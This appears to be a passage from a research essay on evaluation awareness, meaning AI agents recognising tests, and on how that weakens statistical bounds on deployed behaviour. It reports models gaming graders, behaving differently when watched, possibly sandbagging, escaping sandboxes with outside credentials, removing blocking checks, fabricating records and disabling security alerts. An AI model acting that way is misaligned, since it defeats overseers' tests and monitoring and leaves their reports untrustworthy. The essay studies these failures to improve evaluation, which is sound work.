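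Santos-Grueiro cautions that a failed probe doesn't prove the information is gone, because the model may have encoded it in a form this kind of probe can't read. The mutual information I in his theorem is also defined over everything the agent observes, which this training leaves unchanged, so a failed probe doesn't justify setting I to zero in the formula.

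## Do current agents recognise tests and behave differently in them?

How much evaluation awareness undermines a bound in practice depends on how often agents recognise tests and how much their behaviour changes when they do. Recent models often write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test, and some experiments show that this belief affects what they do. It can make a test score too high or too low.

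### Measuring recognition

The simplest way to test whether a model recognises evaluations is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) shows a model a transcript and asks whether it comes from an evaluation or from deployment. The benchmark has 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. Each model produces its own evaluation transcripts, whereas an earlier dataset by Needham and colleagues (2025) used fixed ones from other models.

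The mix of chats and coding sessions can distort the result. Chats make up 76% of the evaluation transcripts and 56% of the deployment transcripts, and the rest are coding sessions. A classifier that labelled every chat "evaluation" and every coding session "deployment" would have a balanced accuracy of 60% without using any sign that a transcript was artificial. Measuring accuracy separately for chats and coding sessions is therefore better.

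A model may also answer correctly when asked but never consider the question while it works, or it may recognise a test and answer falsely. Researchers therefore also search the model's reasoning for remarks about tests, usually with another model as the judge. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 7, and its rubric counts remarks about a "sandbox" or an "artificial scenario", as well as guesses that a user wants to test the model's boundaries. A stricter rubric would give a lower rate for the same transcripts, so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

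This method misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one safety test of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model often remarked on the test in all three of the test's basic scenarios. Because the other scenarios were variants of these, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the test in many cases without mentioning it.

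Researchers can look for such silent recognition in a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does this in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations. Its evaluation texts include TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A probe that separates these questions from natural conversations may detect only the style of benchmark questions. Even if the probe does detect recognition, the model's behaviour may not depend on that recognition.

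### How often recent models suspect a test

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave early figures in a talk. The rate rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning, according to a summary of the talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). During tests, models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted.

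Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, the lab behind the finding, observed this in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, in November 2026. Both expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

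Anthropic also examined the model's activations, using a procedure described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the activations connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

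The model could have recognised a test in more than 43% of the transcripts, because it may recognise one without changing any choice. The judge could also see an influence where there is none. cheema objects that the system card, Anthropic's report on the model, gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. This is a serious gap, because an evaluator can't correct a score without knowing whether it is too high or too low.

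In another test from the same release, Anthropic put the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox with more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. If Anthropic ran each scenario once, the Clopper–Pearson interval for Mythos 5.2 is about 2.4% to 4.0%. The model may have become much safer, or it may have become better at recognising this kind of test, and the narrow interval can't distinguish between these explanations.

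Recognising a test could also help a model hide dangerous capabilities. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a model could deliberately underperform on tests of these capabilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release. Anthropic adds that models may recognise tests more often than its measurements show.

### Six models that did worse in tests

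The most direct evidence comes from Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), a study of six models at OpenAI that compared tests with real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they took a test of whether agents respect warnings and looked for comparable decisions in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

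All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They also wrote about being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

These rates give a lower limit on τ, the total variation distance between an agent's observations in tests and in deployment, because the share of episodes with such a remark can't differ by more than τ between the two settings. The lowest rate in the test exceeds the highest rate in real use by 33.5 points. Ignoring sampling error, τ was therefore at least 0.335 for every model, so the bound |S_dep − S_test| ≤ τ can't limit the shift error to less than 33.5 points.

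Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap mainly to what the models thought the test was measuring. Infobae reports a success rate of 61.3% when a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. The rate was 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An agent that suspects such an attack has a reason to ignore the warning.

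The overall success rate in the test was 46.1%. It would have been about 15 points higher if the models had succeeded as often across all episodes as they did in those where they guessed correctly. That increase is larger than the smallest gap but less than half the largest, although the models with the largest gaps also guessed wrong most often. The guesses could also reflect the scenarios, since a warning that looks like an attack may be both easier to misread and harder to handle correctly.

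The gap may also have other causes. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so the test cases may have been harder. For these six models, a lower bound on the success rate in tests would also have held in real use. But the gap could go the other way in other tests, making a model look better than it is.

### Changing what the prompt says about a test

To separate cause from correlation, researchers change what a model is told and keep the task the same. When Hsu and Arnesen told agents that they were in an evaluation, the agents' performance didn't change significantly. Telling them the correct objective raised performance substantially, and telling them an incorrect one lowered it.

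This shows that beliefs about the objective can change behaviour, but not that an agent's unprompted guesses change it as much. A sentence such as "this tests whether you respect warnings" also tells the agent what to do. A user who wrote "please respect warnings" might get much the same improvement without mentioning a test.

A small experiment with Fable 5.2 had a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed the model in an environment that tempts it to cheat, and added a line to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%, but reduced Fable 5.1's share only from 57% to 53%.

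If an evaluator ran 100 episodes with this line and saw seven cases of cheating, her Clopper–Pearson interval would be 3% to 14%. The rate without the line was 34%, so a single sentence in the prompt can change the cheating rate by much more than the sampling error.

peralice calls the result very tentative, since it comes from a few days' work on one conspicuous environment. It doesn't necessarily contradict the null result from Hsu and Arnesen, because a line about measuring "agent behaviour" gives a hint about the objective as well as announcing a test. In the same experiments, Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed grader, so it doesn't behave well in every test.

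### Changing the model's activations

Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition of tests by steering, which leaves the prompt unchanged. They find a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and subtract a multiple of it while the model runs.

Anthropic used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become more aware of tests during the later stages of training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers derived directions from pairs of opposite statements, such as that a scenario was fictional or real, and from features that a separate tool had found in the activations. Steering made the model mention tests less often. Hobbhahn points out in his talk, transcribed in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that suppressing some features, such as one for fake or suspicious content, also increased misaligned behaviour.

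The effects in later models were smaller or more specific. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's report of modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, and limited effects on other evaluations. The intervention reduced remarks about tests but had little effect on unspoken awareness, so a small change in behaviour doesn't show that removing awareness completely would also have a small effect.

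Results for Claude Mythos Preview were similar. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card, steering increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

Steering may change more than a model's belief that it is being tested. A feature for "suspicious content" could also help the model recognise a criminal's request in real use, so suppressing it might make the model less careful everywhere. thezvi considers it fairly easy to check whether awareness of tests is part of how the model recognises misuse. An evaluator could, for example, apply the same steering to recorded requests from real users. If misbehaviour rises as much there as in tests, the rise in tests doesn't show that the model was behaving well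 only because it recognised them. The evaluator could also steer with the same strength in random directions to see how much misbehaviour comes from the disturbance alone.

In the notes on Mythos Preview, which cover six steering conditions, the model generally showed more misaligned behaviour in the conditions where it was more aware of being tested. We would expect the opposite if removing awareness were the main cause of misbehaviour. Six conditions are too few to settle the question, but the pattern is consistent with steering having effects other than changing awareness.

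Together, these experiments make it likely that some models behave differently because they recognise tests. Evaluators can't use the results to correct a score, because the effect varies with the model, the behaviour and the way researchers intervene.

### More realistic tasks

One remedy is to make tests look more like real use. If an evaluator draws realistic tasks at random, an ordinary bound widened by τ holds for deployment. But she still needs an upper limit on τ, and no detector can provide one.

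Ivanov reports making tests of scheming that were indistinguishable from production data. This is encouraging, but another model might detect differences that his method did not. According to Infobae's summary, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that an environment that convinces one generation of models can look artificial to the next. More capable models detect inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular action. An evaluator therefore has to measure test recognition again for every new model, even if the episode set stays the same.

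OpenAI also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. The agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. This search can reveal failures that a random sample would miss, but it doesn't measure how often they occur, because the auditors look for situations that cause them.

### Replaying real conversations

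A developer can avoid inventing tasks by reusing real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI does this:

1. It draws random user messages from recent conversations with an older model.
2. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automatic grader checks the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast for deployment.
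5. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

An ordinary bound applies to the new model's next reply if the conversations are a random sample, the new model's users bring the same mix of conversations, and the replay reproduces the real environment. Replaying conversations brought the rate of signs of evaluation awareness much closer to the rate in production than traditional tests did.

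OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 combinations of release and type of misbehaviour, forecasts from replay had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. In the 13 cases where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, compared with 7 for a set of difficult prompts. With so few cases, an exact paired test can't give a p-value below 0.06, so the advantage is plausible but not firmly established.

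For GPT-5.4, replay was not clearly better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better on 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of the 20 types, and replay did better on 8 of those. This makes it more useful for noticing changes than for estimating a stable rate.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting the reward in training. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, because two cases in 100,000 independent replies would give a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of about 7 per 100,000. OpenAI traced most of its large errors to differences between the replay and the real environment. With a perfect replay environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of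 about 2.5.

This problem is harder for agents because their tools depend on files, websites and other things that change. A replay has to simulate the tools' responses, and a mistake in the simulation can change the agent's behaviour or reveal the test. The new model also writes only one reply, after earlier steps by the old model, so the bound doesn't cover failures that the new agent's own actions would cause over a long episode. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but most of its forecasts concern chats rather than long agent tasks.

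Replaying chats still cannot rule out rare failures. OpenAI set its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, which is also the 95% upper limit after 100,000 independent episodes without a failure. At that rate, 100 million conversations would contain 3,000 failures. The main experiments excluded business customers, programmers who use the model through its API, Codex, and conversations with attached files, so no number of replayed chats can bound the failure rate in those uses without a further assumption.

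Outside researchers usually cannot access private records, but they can replay public ones. OpenAI tested this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, five models and 19 types of misbehaviour. The resulting forecasts were less accurate than those from its own records but still informative. Older public conversations may miss failures that arise from newer uses.

### Scoring real use afterwards

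A developer can avoid simulation by scoring a random sample of real episodes. Then τ is zero, regardless of what the agent recognises. An ordinary bound holds if the scores are accurate, the episodes are independent draws from all the uses the claim covers, and neither the agent nor its uses change afterwards.

Real use has revealed failures that tests missed. OpenAI describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on this behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. The account doesn't include a failure rate, and employees may use an agent differently from customers.

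The main drawback is that failures in the sample cause real harm. A 95% upper limit of p on the failure rate requires roughly 3/p episodes with no failures. Over that many episodes, an agent whose failure rate is exactly p would cause about three failures on average, however small p is.

Large samples also require automatic graders. Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 episodes, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless episode in 1,000. In 30,000 episodes, there would be about three real failures and 30 false alarms, few enough for people to review. Missed failures are harder to handle. If the grader catches only half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after a sample with no confirmed failures is twice as high as it would be with a grader that catches them all.

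An agent can also damage the records that scoring depends on. Infobae reports a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. If failures like this remove episodes from the sample, the observed failure rate will be too low.

A developer can reduce the harm by first giving the agent real tasks where mistakes are easy to reverse. A bound from these episodes covers only such tasks, and an agent that recognises higher stakes could still behave differently when mistakes are harder to reverse.
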